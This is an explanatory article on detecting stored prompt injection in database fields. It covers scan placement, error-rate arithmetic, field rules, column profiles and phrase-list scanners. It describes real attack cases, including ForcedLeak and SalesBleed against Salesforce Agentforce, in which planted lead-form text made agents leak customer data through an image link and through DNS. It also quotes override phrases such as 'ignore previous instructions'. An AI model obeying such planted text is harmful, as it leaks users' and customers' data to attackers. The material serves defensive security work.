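# Detecting malicious instructions in database fields before a language model reads them

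## How stored text reaches a language model and where a detector can check it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a piece of text, called the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies build LLMs into help desks, sales tools and online shops to answer questions about the company's records. Outsiders write much of the text in those records, such as support tickets, sales enquiries, product reviews and delivery notes. Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that will enter a prompt, so that the model follows them instead of doing the task its developer set. The attack is a stored prompt injection if the text is stored in a database or other data store until a model reads it and treats it as an instruction. A detector is software that scores how likely a piece of text is to contain such an instruction, ideally before the model reads it.

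Practitioners take the threat seriously, although few attacks are publicly recorded. In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, placed prompt injection first among LLM risks for the third year running. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard against injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public incident databases. That is plausible but hard to check from outside, and the number of attacks any one database will face remains very uncertain.

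### From a web form to a prompt

Suppose an online shop's order form has a box for delivery instructions, and a stranger types a paragraph of commands into it. The shop's software saves the paragraph as one field, the value where a row (this order) meets a column (delivery instructions), and nothing else happens yet. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes the same delay with a planted job posting, which does harm only when somebody later asks a chatbot which jobs are open.

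Weeks later, an employee asks the shop's assistant what this customer bought. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, by Sean Park of the security company Trend Micro, divides what follows into four steps. First, an LLM classifies the question to find the right part of the database. Second, it translates the question into SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Third, the database runs the query and returns the matching rows without using a model. Fourth, the application pastes those rows into a prepared prompt that asks the LLM to summarise them. The stranger's paragraph is now in the same prompt as the developer's instruction.

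In Park's scenario, which uses a trial agent and a sample database, the model abandons the summary and sends the employee's colleagues a phishing email, a message designed to lure them to a malicious site. It can do this only because the assistant has permission to send email. Without that permission, the same text could still falsify the summary. Other researchers have demonstrated similar attacks through a lead form in Salesforce, the customer-management software, and through support tickets in a database hosted by Supabase.

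Many applications search by meaning instead of writing SQL. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application finds stored passages that resemble the user's question and adds them to the prompt. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* gives the example of a form where people enter their favourite books. An attacker instead enters an instruction to ignore all other entries and name a particular book. The search retrieves this entry along with a real one, and the application reports the attacker's book as someone else's favourite. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) attributes the weakness to the step that combines retrieved passages with the prompt, which treats all passages alike and has no protection of its own.

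*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that one planted passage can affect every user whose question retrieves it. A defence that inspects only what the user typed will miss that passage. Operators also can't rely on staff to notice it, because an injection can work without being visible to people, as long as the model processes it (OWASP, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*).

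### Direct, indirect and stored injection

The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2025) classifies prompt injections by the attacker's position. In a direct injection, the attacker is the system's primary user and types the instructions into the conversation. In an indirect injection, a third party puts the instructions in a document, web page or record that the system will read, and the primary user is often the victim.

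*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that end with the session in which the text arrived from attacks that survive into a later one. Both direct and indirect attacks can be stored. A user might plant text directly in an assistant's long-term memory, or a stranger might plant it indirectly through a web form. The closest precedent in ordinary web security is stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves a script in, say, a comment, and the script runs in the browser of each later visitor.

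Xie and colleagues split the attack into injection, persistence, incorporation (the stored text enters a later prompt) and activation (it changes what the model does). They measured the last three stages in 486 test cases on five models. In each case, an agent, meaning an LLM that can use tools such as file storage and email, received a malicious request. The experimenters then ended the session, kept only the stored data and opened a new session with an innocent request. On average, the agents saved the planted content in 77.4% of cases. The saved content entered the later prompt in 86.3% of those cases, and it changed the model's behaviour in 64.6% of the cases where it entered the prompt. The whole chain succeeded in 41.9% of cases, ranging from 7.5% for Llama-3.1-8B on travel tasks to 73.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on financial ones.

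These figures apply only roughly to a customer database, since the agents kept their data in memories, files and tools. An attacker using a web form also has no trouble getting text stored, because the application saves whatever the visitor submits. The activation figure is therefore more relevant for a planted row that has already reached a prompt.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

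SQL injection has a similar cause. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* traces it to applications that build database queries by joining strings, some of which come from the user. A visitor can then alter the query by typing SQL into a form. The standard remedy is the parameterised query, in which the developer writes the query with placeholders and the application passes the values to the database engine separately. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the engine can then never interpret an input as an instruction, whatever it contains.

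The shop in the example may well have saved the delivery instructions with a parameterised query. This protects the database engine, which treats the paragraph as data, but not the LLM that reads the paragraph a month later.

A prompt has no empty places of this kind. NIST attributes many LLM vulnerabilities to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. The developer's instruction, the employee's question and the stranger's paragraph form a single sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) explain in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* why escaping, an older technique, also fails. Escaping marks special characters so that a parser treats them as plain text. It works for SQL because SQL has a well-defined parser, but an LLM has no fixed grammar of commands, so almost any sentence might act as a command.

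Measurements in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) support this account. The paper formally defines a measure of how well a model separates instructions from data, and a version that researchers can calculate from the model's outputs. Every model tested scored poorly, and rewording the prompt or training the model further either helped little or made the model less useful. Those models are now old, and researchers have since tried to build the separation in. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture that rotates the embeddings of data tokens (the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model) so that data and instructions have different representations. The 2026 results of Xie and colleagues suggest that models in use still lack a dependable barrier between the two.

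Developers get differing advice on how far to treat prompt injection like SQL injection. NVIDIA recommends sanitising user input, as developers do against SQL injection. David C calls the comparison dangerous because it encourages developers to expect a complete cure that may never exist. Each position is defensible for some columns. A field for book titles can have a strict length limit and a fixed format, which leaves an attacker little room, but a support ticket has to accept whatever a customer needs to write, including sentences that sound like orders.

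One way to get real separation is to keep the stored value away from the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a database assistant in which the LLM writes the query but never receives the result, so nothing in the database can influence it. However, the model then cannot judge whether the data answer the question. A product that summarises tickets cannot work this way because the model has to read them, so its developers use detectors.

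### Three places to scan

A detector can examine a value when the application writes it, in a batch job that runs over stored data, or when a query returns it.

The application has the most information about where text came from when it saves the text to the database. It can pass the detector the form and column the value belongs to, whether the author has an account or is anonymous, and what else the author entered in the same submission. Checking the text then delays the person who submits the form once, and a one-second wait matters little. NVIDIA's suggestions for the book form (limit the length, parse the entry, convert it to another format) apply at this stage.

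A detector that scans a value at write time has no access to the question that will later retrieve it or to the text that will appear beside it in the prompt. Two fields can each look harmless and form an instruction only when a query joins them. Write-time scanning also misses rows that were in the table before the operator installed the detector and rows that arrive by another route, such as a bulk import. Unless someone rescans the table, a value that passed an earlier version of the detector keeps its pass after the detector improves. Xie and colleagues argue on related grounds that filtering at the time of interaction cannot be sufficient, since text that seems inert on arrival may matter only when a later session uses it.

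A batch scan partly makes up for this. It can reach every old row and compare each value with others, looking for length or vocabulary that is unusual for the column, near-copies in other rows, or a burst of similar entries from one author. *CleanBase* (2026) takes this approach to the document stores behind RAG systems, examining the documents collectively. It criticises general-purpose detectors for judging each document in isolation and for relying on explicit instructions in the text. NVIDIA likewise proposes periodic checks for outliers, which a person then reviews. Nobody waits for a batch job, so the operator can use a slower and more expensive detector.

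A batch job leaves new text unchecked between runs. If it runs every night, a model may read a planted row for most of a day before the detector examines it. The job also runs without a user's question, and it will miss instructions that appear only when fields are combined, unless the operator has it combine them as the application would.

At query time, the detector can examine the exact text about to enter the prompt, after every join, together with the user's question. The question helps because a list of commands is a natural answer to a request for installation steps but a strange one to a request for a customer's last order. Old and imported rows get the same check as new ones. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) uses a small specialised model at this point, which runs locally and handles only injections that arrive through retrieval.

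Scanning query results makes the user wait longer for every answer, and the delay grows with the amount of text returned. The detector may also have less information about where the text came from, because the query may not have fetched the author's name or the date. Another application that reads the same table without going through the detector has no protection, and a planted row goes unnoticed as long as no query returns it.

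Summers and colleagues propose storing the result of a write-time check with each row so that the database can use it at query time. Every row has a mark, "sanitized", which is false by default for anything that a user or agent writes. It becomes true after a check, such as a pattern match or a person's approval, so it is only as reliable as that check. The database then rewrites each query to drop any output row that depends on an unchecked input row, including one that entered through a join. This deliberately conservative rule is awkward for totals, because a single unchecked order among a thousand removes the sum of them all. Their early speed tests found almost no slowdown for most queries, but those tests used a different rule, about the number of contributing rows.

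### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector usually gives each text a numerical score, for example between 0 and 1, and flags every text that scores above a threshold chosen by the operator. Each scanned text falls into one of four groups: flagged malicious texts (true positives, TP), flagged harmless texts (false positives, FP), malicious texts that pass (false negatives, FN) and harmless texts that pass (true negatives, TN). The usual measures of a detector's performance are ratios of these counts.

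| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of malicious texts that the detector flags |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of harmless texts that the detector flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged texts that are malicious |
| Base rate (b) | (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | Share of all scanned texts that are malicious |

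Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and also flags more harmless text, so a true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Neither rate depends on how common attacks are. Precision does:

precision = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

When b is very small, the term for harmless texts dominates the denominator, and even a detector with good rates produces mostly false alarms.

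An operator can estimate precision by reviewing the flagged texts, but the true-positive rate also requires a count of the attacks the detector missed. Nobody has that count for a live database, so published true-positive rates come from test sets in which researchers already know which texts are attacks.

The chance of a false flag also depends on how many pieces of text the detector checks separately. Suppose a detector has a false-positive rate of 1% per field and a question returns 50 harmless fields. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. An operator who scans at query time therefore needs a much lower rate per field than one who scans each form submission once.

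### Responses to a flag

Blocking is the most drastic response. At write time, the application refuses the submission; at query time, it withholds the row or abandons the query, and the design by Summers and colleagues allows either. A false alarm can then stop a customer's complaint from reaching the company or silently leave a record out of an answer.

Stripping removes the suspicious passage and keeps the rest. NIST lists filtering instructions out of third-party data among the proposed defences. Stripping preserves more information than blocking, but the detector has to find where the instruction begins and ends. Overwriting the stored value would also alter a customer's words, so it is safer to strip the copy that goes into the prompt and leave the original in the table.

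Labelling leaves the text whole and marks it as untrusted in the prompt, for example by enclosing it in tags. David C says this can make injection harder. Because a false alarm does little harm here, an operator can label at a low threshold, or label every outside value regardless of its score. The model still reads the text and may follow instructions in it.

Quarantine holds text back from the model until someone has reviewed it. This suits write-time and batch scanning, where a few hours' delay may be tolerable, but works poorly at query time, when the user is waiting for an answer. Reviewers can also only check a limited amount of text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* raises the same problem with asking users to approve each data transfer, because the number of requests grows with the number of questions and database accesses.

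Logging records the flag and lets the text through. It does not stop that attack, but David C expects attackers will usually have to refine their attempts, so a record of failed ones can give early warning. An operator can also run a new detector in this mode for a few weeks to learn how often it flags ordinary customers before letting it block them.

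## Field rules and column profiles: the Salesforce lead form

Some detectors use no language model. A field rule specifies what a field may contain, such as at most 40 characters, and the application rejects or repairs any value that breaks it. A column profile describes the values a column already holds, such as their usual length, and software uses it to flag new values that don't fit. Both need little enough computation to run on every form submission. A flaw that researchers found in Salesforce in 2025 shows where these checks help, because the lead form had four fields with low character limits and one with a very high limit.

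The Web-to-Lead feature in Salesforce's customer relationship management (CRM) software lets a company put a form on a public website or use one at a trade show. The CRM saves whatever a visitor enters as a lead, the record of a possible customer. Employees can then ask about leads through Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents.

### How ForcedLeak worked

On 28 July 2025, the Israeli company Noma Security told Salesforce that a stranger could use this form to extract customer data. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak and published its report, which described a demonstration attack, on 25 September. The Hacker News (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.4 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports an initial rating of 9.1. CVSS scores reflect how much damage a flaw could do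 and how easily, not how often anyone has used it.

Martin (2025), in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, describes how Noma's researchers prepared the attack. They first asked Agentforce a general-knowledge question unrelated to sales. The agent answered, which suggested that it would accept requests outside its job. They then compared the form's fields and chose Description, a free-text box, because it had room for instructions with several steps. Lastly, they looked for a request that an employee might plausibly make, and settled on asking the agent to check a particular lead, respond to that person's questions and draft an email with the results.

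When the employee made this request, the agent retrieved the lead and followed both the employee's request and the planted text. It looked up the email addresses of other leads and wrote a reply that referred to an image on an outside server. Loading the image sent the addresses to that server. Salesforce had a content security policy, which lists the domains from which a page may load images, but one domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. Noma says that no data could have left without this gap.

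The employee had told the agent to answer the questions people asked in the form, which makes the planted text harder to detect than a list of commands in a name field would be. People often ask questions in sales forms, and Noma phrased much of its text as questions too. A detector that flagged every description containing questions or requests would have caught the planted text, but it would also have flagged a large share of the genuine enquiries.

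### Salesforce's fix and a second attack

Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July. It took back the expired domain and, from 8 September, enforced a control called Trusted URLs, which stops agents from sending output to web addresses outside an approved list. Salesforce confirmed to Martin that it had released patches to do this. Administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*.

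In August, Salesforce had also started requiring agents to get human confirmation before certain actions. Its *Security Advisories* list this requirement for changes to contact records on 14 August and for eight more actions on 25 August, including cancelling an order and resetting a password. The advisories give prompt injection as the reason but do not connect the requirement to Noma's report.

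These measures restrict what an agent can do after it has read the text, but they do not stop the form from accepting the text or the model from reading it. There is a good argument for starting there, because a list of approved addresses works regardless of how the attacker words the injection, and nobody has to distinguish an odd enquiry from a hostile one. Simon Willison, in a blog post also titled *ForcedLeak*, calls the flaw a classic "lethal trifecta", his term for an agent that reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, and Salesforce worked on the agent's ability to send information out.

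The third was hard to remove completely. In September 2026, the security company Zenity published another attack through the same form, which it named SalesBleed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* reports that the planted text made an agent collect data such as company names and deal sizes. The data then left through the domain name system, the internet's address directory, bypassing the Trusted URLs control. The victim did not have to click anything, because the agent only had to process the lead as usual. Zenity had told Salesforce in June, and Salesforce fixed the flaw on 18 August.

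Capsule Security found injections through public forms in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), and both vendors issued patches. A check on the stored field gives the operator another chance to stop the attack when the control on outbound addresses has a flaw, but it would not replace that control.

### Rules for each field

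Noma's report, which Nytro (2025) reposted on a security forum as *ForcedLeak*, recommends strict input validation and injection detection on every field that outsiders can fill in. Noma also claims that real-time detection and tighter controls on the agent's tools would have prevented the attack. Noma sells security for AI agents, and the report includes no test of that claim. According to the report, the form allows up to 40 characters each for the first name and company, 80 each for the last name and email address, and 42,000 for the description. Noma rated the first four fields "too limited" for an injection and the description optimal.

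A **type rule** requires a value to be a particular kind of data. On this form, it suits the email field, where the application can require a name, an @ sign and a domain, with no spaces. On other forms, it suits dates, quantities and menus. A menu is the safest case because the application can reject anything not on its own list, which keeps out any text written by a stranger.

**Maximum length.** Salesforce already limited the length of the two name fields, the company and the email address. This protection is substantial but incomplete, because an order to disregard earlier instructions fits in 40 characters, and the four fields together hold 240 characters, all of which may enter the same prompt. Noma's report mentions no attempt to attack through these fields, so this rule's rating is based on judgement rather than testing.

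The description field accepts 42,000 characters, but the text that Noma planted is only about 400 characters long. A limit of 2,000 characters would have let it through, though it would still keep very long values from reaching reviewers and slower detectors.

**Permitted characters.** A name field can accept letters, accents, spaces, apostrophes, hyphens and full stops. A company field also needs digits and signs such as "&". Both have to accept letters from every alphabet customers use, because allowing only A to Z would reject real names. Refusing angle brackets, braces and slashes keeps out code and most web addresses, but not a sentence in plain words, so these short fields still need their length limits.

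**No markup or links.** The security vendor Nudge Security recommends this rule specifically for Web-to-Lead data. It advises operators to strip HTML (the code that formats web pages) and scripts, block template markers (placeholders that software fills in later) and refuse references to outside resources. Of the five rules here, only this one would have changed the ForcedLeak text, which contained HTML pointing to the outside image.

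Removing links would still have left the rest of the text, including the instruction to provide other people's email addresses. The agent could have put those addresses in the draft email to the supposed customer, and the employee would have had to notice them before sending it. A genuine buyer may also paste a link to their own website, so there is reason to remove links only from the copy of the text that goes into the prompt.

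A rule that removes invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces and marks that control text direction, should apply to every field, because an attacker can use some of them to hide text that a model still processes. Persian spelling and some emoji depend on invisible characters, so the rule needs a list of exceptions to avoid damaging honest messages.

| Rule | Fields it protects well | Effect on the Description field |
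|---|---|---|
| Type | Email | None, since any text is valid |
| Maximum length | First name, last name, company, email | Small, since a short text is enough for an attack |
| Permitted characters | First name, last name, company, email | Small, since plain prose uses ordinary characters |
| No markup or links | All five | Removes code and outside references, leaves the sentences |
| Removal of invisible characters | All five | Removes hidden text, leaves visible text |

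The application should first remove invisible characters and convert the text to a standard form, then check its length, characters and links, and then save exactly the string it checked. If it cleans the text after checking it, the stored value may break a rule that the original passed. The checks also have to run on the server, because a program can submit data to a public form directly and bypass the limits built into the web page.

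Noma also recommends auditing all existing leads. Field rules suit this batch scan because an ordinary database query can count characters and search for angle brackets in every row, without the expense of running a model on each one.

NVIDIA recommends length limits, parsing and conversion, which suit narrow applications such as its book form, where developers can define a fixed structure for the entries (a data model). Conversion can achieve more than filtering. If the application matches what a visitor typed to a book in its own catalogue and stores the catalogue number, the prompt will contain the catalogue's title and none of the visitor's text. A CRM could do the same with company names by matching them to a business register, but new firms missing from the register would require extra work.

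The principle of least privilege gives each person or program only the access it needs. NVIDIA extends this principle to the format and content of data as well as to who may add data. For less structured data, NVIDIA tells developers to think carefully about the sources and about everyone who has ever been able to write to them, but it proposes no comparable rules. Its post reports no measurements.

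### Learning what a column normally holds

Someone has to write field rules for each column, and a large database may have hundreds of columns with no documented limits. A column profile derives limits from the data instead. The calculation below uses the number of characters, but the same steps work for the share of digits or the number of lines or punctuation marks. Its columns are all illustrative.

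Take five company names with lengths of 11, 14, 18, 24 and 29 characters. The median, or middle value, is 18. The distances from the median are 7, 4, 0, 6 and 11, and the median of those distances is 6. This second figure is the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how far a typical value lies from the middle. A new value x then gets a robust z-score:

robust z = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

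The factor 0.6745 scales the score so that, in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, it equals the number of standard deviations between x and the centre. Half of all values in such a distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations. A common choice is to flag values that score above 3.5 or below −3.5.

The usual z-score, which uses the mean and standard deviation, is a poor choice when the data may already include an attack, because the attack can inflate both. Suppose the longest of the five names is a planted text of 420 characters instead of a name of 29. The median stays at 18 and the MAD at 6, but the mean rises from 19.2 to 97.4 and the standard deviation from about 7 to about 180. The planted text then has a usual z-score of only 1.8, which looks unremarkable. Hostile rows can move the median and MAD arbitrarily far only if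 they make up about half of the column.

In a company column with a median of 18 and a MAD of 6, a 420-character value has a robust z-score of 0.6745 × 402 / 6, or about 45. This is far above a threshold of 3.5, at which the software would flag every name longer than 49 characters. The profile would be redundant on the Salesforce form, which limits company names to 40 characters. It is useful for columns with a high limit or none, and for bulk imports that bypass the form.

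If a description column has a median length of 240 characters and a MAD of 180, a 600-character description scores 0.6745 × 360 / 180, or 1.35, and passes. A description reaches the threshold of 3.5 only when it is longer than about 1,170 characters. The text in Noma's demonstration is just over a third of that length and would score about 0.6 in this column.

Lowering the threshold enough to catch Noma's text would also flag at least half of the ordinary enquiries. The MAD is the median distance from the median, so half of the existing values are at least that far above or below it and have scores of at least 0.6745, ignoring sign.

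The two columns differ in how much their genuine entries vary. Company names are similar in length, so a paragraph among them stands out. Sales enquiries range from one line to several paragraphs, so an attacker can easily write something of average length. A length profile therefore works on narrow fields but is nearly useless on free text, where Noma put its instructions.

Other features work somewhat better. Noma's text contained HTML brackets, which few sales enquiries contain. But if more than half of the descriptions have no brackets, the median and the MAD are both zero, and the formula divides by zero. The software then needs a special case, such as flagging any value that has brackets. This amounts to the rule against markup, which the operator could have written without statistics.

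Profiles also need maintenance. If the marketing department adds a question to the form, enquiries get longer, and the detector raises false alarms until it has learned from the new ones. If it learns from everything that arrives, an attacker who floods a quiet form with submissions can shift what counts as normal. An operator can prevent this by training the detector only on leads that staff have reviewed, although there will be fewer of them and they may not be typical. A Chinese sentence uses far fewer characters than its English translation, so an international form may need a separate profile for each language.

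Data engineers have long used software that learns what a column should contain and raises an alert when new data do not fit. It is mainly meant to catch accidents, such as a date column that changes format or a supplier's feed that delivers blanks. Many of these checks compare whole batches. One planted lead among a thousand new ones changes the share of unusual values by only 0.1 percentage points, so a batch check will probably miss it. To use such software against prompt injection, an operator would need to have it score individual rows and test it on planted examples. A good record of catching accidents is weak evidence that it would catch attacks, because attackers can write text that looks normal.

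For the Description field, this leaves methods that examine the wording. Nudge Security advises companies to search recent leads for HTML tags, unusual phrasing and text that resembles instructions, which in practice means searching for a list of phrases. NVIDIA's outlier check flags entries whose embeddings lie far from the rest. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, can also be used to look for odd wording. Reviewers should see the stored value of each flagged entry with its markup and invisible characters displayed, since the normal CRM screen may hide the suspicious text.

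## Signature matching: keyword lists run over web pages

The simplest way to examine the wording of a free-text field is to search it for phrases or patterns that attackers have used before. These are called signatures, and antivirus programs and spam filters have relied on them for decades. A signature scanner takes little compute, needs no language model and can show a reviewer exactly which words caused a flag. It misses any attack whose wording is not on its list, and it flags harmless text that happens to use the same words.

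### From a phrase list to a score

The scanner first normalises the text, converting variants of the same wording into one form. It typically changes capitals to lower case, reduces runs of spaces and line breaks to a single space, and replaces look-alike characters with standard ones. Without this step, a double space would break a match. The scanner works on a copy, so the table keeps what the customer wrote.

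The scanner then searches the copy for signatures. Some are fixed phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". Others are regular expressions, which describe patterns in text. A single regular expression can match many phrasings by requiring a verb from one list (ignore, disregard, forget), allowing up to three words of any kind, and then requiring a noun from another list (instructions, rules, commands).

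Each signature has a severity or confidence value, which its author usually sets by judgement, and the scanner combines the values of all matches into one score. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes prompt-shield, the author's own open-source scanner. The basic version has 26 regular-expression detectors for attacks such as overriding instructions or extracting the developer's prompt. Prompt-shield takes the highest confidence among the detectors that matched and adds a bonus if more than one matched.

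Suppose a delivery note matches one detector with a confidence of 0.45 and another with 0.40, and the bonus is 0.10 (all three figures are illustrative). The note scores 0.55, which is 0.45 plus the bonus. In Munirathinam's tests, a score of 0.5 counted as a detection, so this note would count although neither match reaches 0.5 alone. Munirathinam criticises the rule because it ignores how reliable each detector has been and counts related signals twice, for example when two detectors react to the same four words.

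The right severity also depends on the column. In the delivery-instructions field of an online shop, "Please ignore previous instructions and leave the parcel at number 12" is an ordinary message from a customer whose plans have changed. It contains the best-known attack signature word for word, so normalising the text can't distinguish it from an attack. An operator would have to give the phrase a low severity in this column or send matches to a second check.

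### How many attacks the patterns catch

Munirathinam ran the regular expressions alone on 8,276 attacks from three collections by other researchers, none of which had been used to design the scanner. The expressions flagged 5,218 attacks, or 63%. The rate was 55% on the largest collection, from the vulnerability scanner Garak, 64% on attack templates by Liu and colleagues, and 85% on InjecAgent, which places attacks in the text that an agent's tools return.

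Detection rates varied more by type of attack than by collection. They averaged about 92% for attacks that openly override earlier instructions and about 99% for attempts to extract data, which often contain a web address or an account identifier. The average was about 37% for subtler indirect injections, which look like ordinary requests and contain no override words. Munirathinam concludes that pattern matching can detect at most 35 to 45% of these subtler attacks. That range is rough, since results in individual tests ranged from 12% to 75%, but the gap between open and subtle attacks is too large to be explained by a single collection.

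Noma's Salesforce text had features of both groups, since it combined ordinary-looking questions with a link that patterns would tend to catch.

The same rules can also score very differently on different test sets. The regular expressions caught 978 of 1,000 attack emails from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge, but only 1 of 60 attacks in a widely used set published by the company deepset. According to Munirathinam, most of the emails use the direct override phrases that the rules target, while most of the deepset attacks are paraphrases.

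### Seven techniques from other fields

Munirathinam proposes seven additions to prompt-shield, each taken from a field outside LLM security. Four exist as working code and three are designs.

**Sequence alignment**, from bioinformatics, comes closest to ordinary signature matching. The Smith-Waterman algorithm finds similar stretches in two DNA or protein sequences, even where some units have been changed or inserted. Prompt-shield applies it to words, comparing a text with 187 stored attack phrases. It adds 3 points for an identical word and 2 for a synonym from one of 15 groups, and deducts 1 for an unrelated word or a gap. It flags the text if the normalised score exceeds 0.6.

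A search for the exact phrase "ignore all previous instructions" would miss the text "disregard every prior directive". If all four pairs of words are in the synonym groups, the text earns 8 of the 12 points an exact copy would earn. That gives a score of about 0.67, just above the threshold.

| Test set | Attacks flagged by the patterns | Attacks flagged with alignment added | Harmless texts flagged by the patterns | Harmless texts flagged with alignment added |
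|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 1 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 0 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| LLMail-Inject | 978 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 | none in the set | none in the set |
| AgentDojo (simulated agent tasks) | 17 of 35 | 18 of 35 | 11 of 97 | 14 of 97 |
| NotInject (harmless texts with words common in attacks) | none in the set | none in the set | 3 of 339 | 13 of 339 |

Alignment still missed 46 of the 60 deepset attacks and quadrupled the false alarms on NotInject. Munirathinam traces the false alarms to overly broad synonym groups. A request for the instructions for a chemistry demonstration scores highly because it resembles an attempt to reveal a model's own instructions, and a customer asking for dishwasher instructions might set off the same alarm. Trained classifiers have a similar weakness, known as over-defence. Munirathinam also found that an attacker who knows the public synonym lists can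 evade the alignment detector, so it is better suited to catching people who reuse old attacks.

**Stylometric discontinuity** comes from forensic linguistics, where experts compare writing habits to identify an author. An injection puts a second author's words into a document, so the style may change where the planted text begins. The detector slides a window of 50 tokens along the text in steps of 25. For each window it calculates nine features, including average word length, the share of capitals and the share of imperative verbs, and scales them so that they sum to 1. It then compares neighbouring windows P and Q using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

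JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

The result is 0 if the two windows have identical features, and it grows as they differ. The detector flags the text if the result is large enough at any point. It ignores anything shorter than 100 tokens because the features are unstable in small samples, so it can't check most database fields. Even Noma's text, at about 400 characters, would be at or below the limit.

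**Fatigue tracking** takes its idea from engineering, where many small loads can break a beam that survives one large load. Someone who is testing a detector's limits may send a series of texts that each score slightly below the threshold. For each source, prompt-shield keeps a moving average of these near misses:

average now = λ × (1 for a near miss, otherwise 0) + (1 − λ) × previous average

The constant λ sets how much the latest text counts. Once the average exceeds a trigger level, prompt-shield lowers the threshold for that source until a quiet period has passed. In Munirathinam's test, ten texts with a score of 0.65 got through at a threshold of 0.7, and prompt-shield then blocked an eleventh from the same source at 0.63. This confirms that the code works, but it is little evidence of how the method would perform against real attackers. The method suits write-time scanning, but it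 cannot help against someone who submits a single text.

**Honeypot tools** are fake tools with tempting names that an operator adds to an agent's list. No honest task needs them, so a call to one is strong evidence that something has misled the agent. Munirathinam claims perfect precision for such calls, based on this reasoning and 20 software tests rather than a trial in use. However, the call comes only after the model has read the planted text. The detector can also scan text for the fake names, with a confidence of 0.95. The claim of perfect precision does not cover these scans, which might well flag harmless text, such as an IT company's support ticket that mentions a tool called "admin_shell".

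The three designs need further work before anyone can test them. One borrows prediction markets from economics to give detectors with better records more weight in the combined score. This would address the double counting described above, but the operator would first need a history of correctly labelled scans. Another applies signal processing to perplexity to find a sudden spike where planted text begins. The third is taint tracking, from compiler research, which labels each piece of text with its origin and blocks tool calls whose arguments come from an untrusted source. It resembles the "sanitized" mark that Summers and colleagues propose for database rows, except that the label follows the text into the agent's actions.

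Munirathinam first tested the style detector on 80 synthetic documents that were built with knowledge of what the detector measures. The detector raised the number of attacks caught from 24 to all 30, with no false alarms on the 50 harmless documents. The planted texts were in a shouting, official style that differed sharply from the calm prose around them.

A later test used 50 documents generated from templates (emails, meeting notes, wiki pages, incident reports and specifications). Thirty contained planted instructions in the same businesslike tone as the rest of the document. The style detector, used alone, caught none of them and flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents, both wiki pages that switched from lists to prose. The regular expressions, alignment and style detector together caught 22 of the 30, again with 2 false alarms. These were probably the same two wiki pages, in which case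 the style detector added false alarms and no detections.

The combined scanner caught all 18 attempts to steal data, change the model's role or misuse tools. It caught 3 of 6 attempts to override instructions and 1 of 6 attempts to extract the developer's prompt. It mainly missed attacks where the planted sentence resembled something a colleague might ask. These figures are very uncertain because each group had only six attacks. The documents were machine-generated, but they are closer to business records than most test sets are.

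### A search of 1.2 billion web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) provides the best available evidence of how a phrase list behaves on a large store of text that nobody selected for testing, which small test sets cannot show. Its search covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

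The team began with phrases from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations of attacks. They identified recurring structures, such as commands to override instructions, change the model's role or reveal the context it has been given. They then collected alternative wordings for each part of a structure and substituted them in. For example, five verbs, four words for "previous" and five for "instructions" would yield 100 phrases from one structure. After removing duplicates, the team had 3,963 phrases.

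The team used the Aho–Corasick algorithm to search for all the phrases at once. It combines them into a tree in which phrases with the same beginning share a path. The program reads each page once, character by character, and follows the paths. When a character doesn't fit, it jumps to the longest partial match still possible instead of going back in the text. The running time depends mainly on the length of the page, so adding another thousand phrases barely slows the search.

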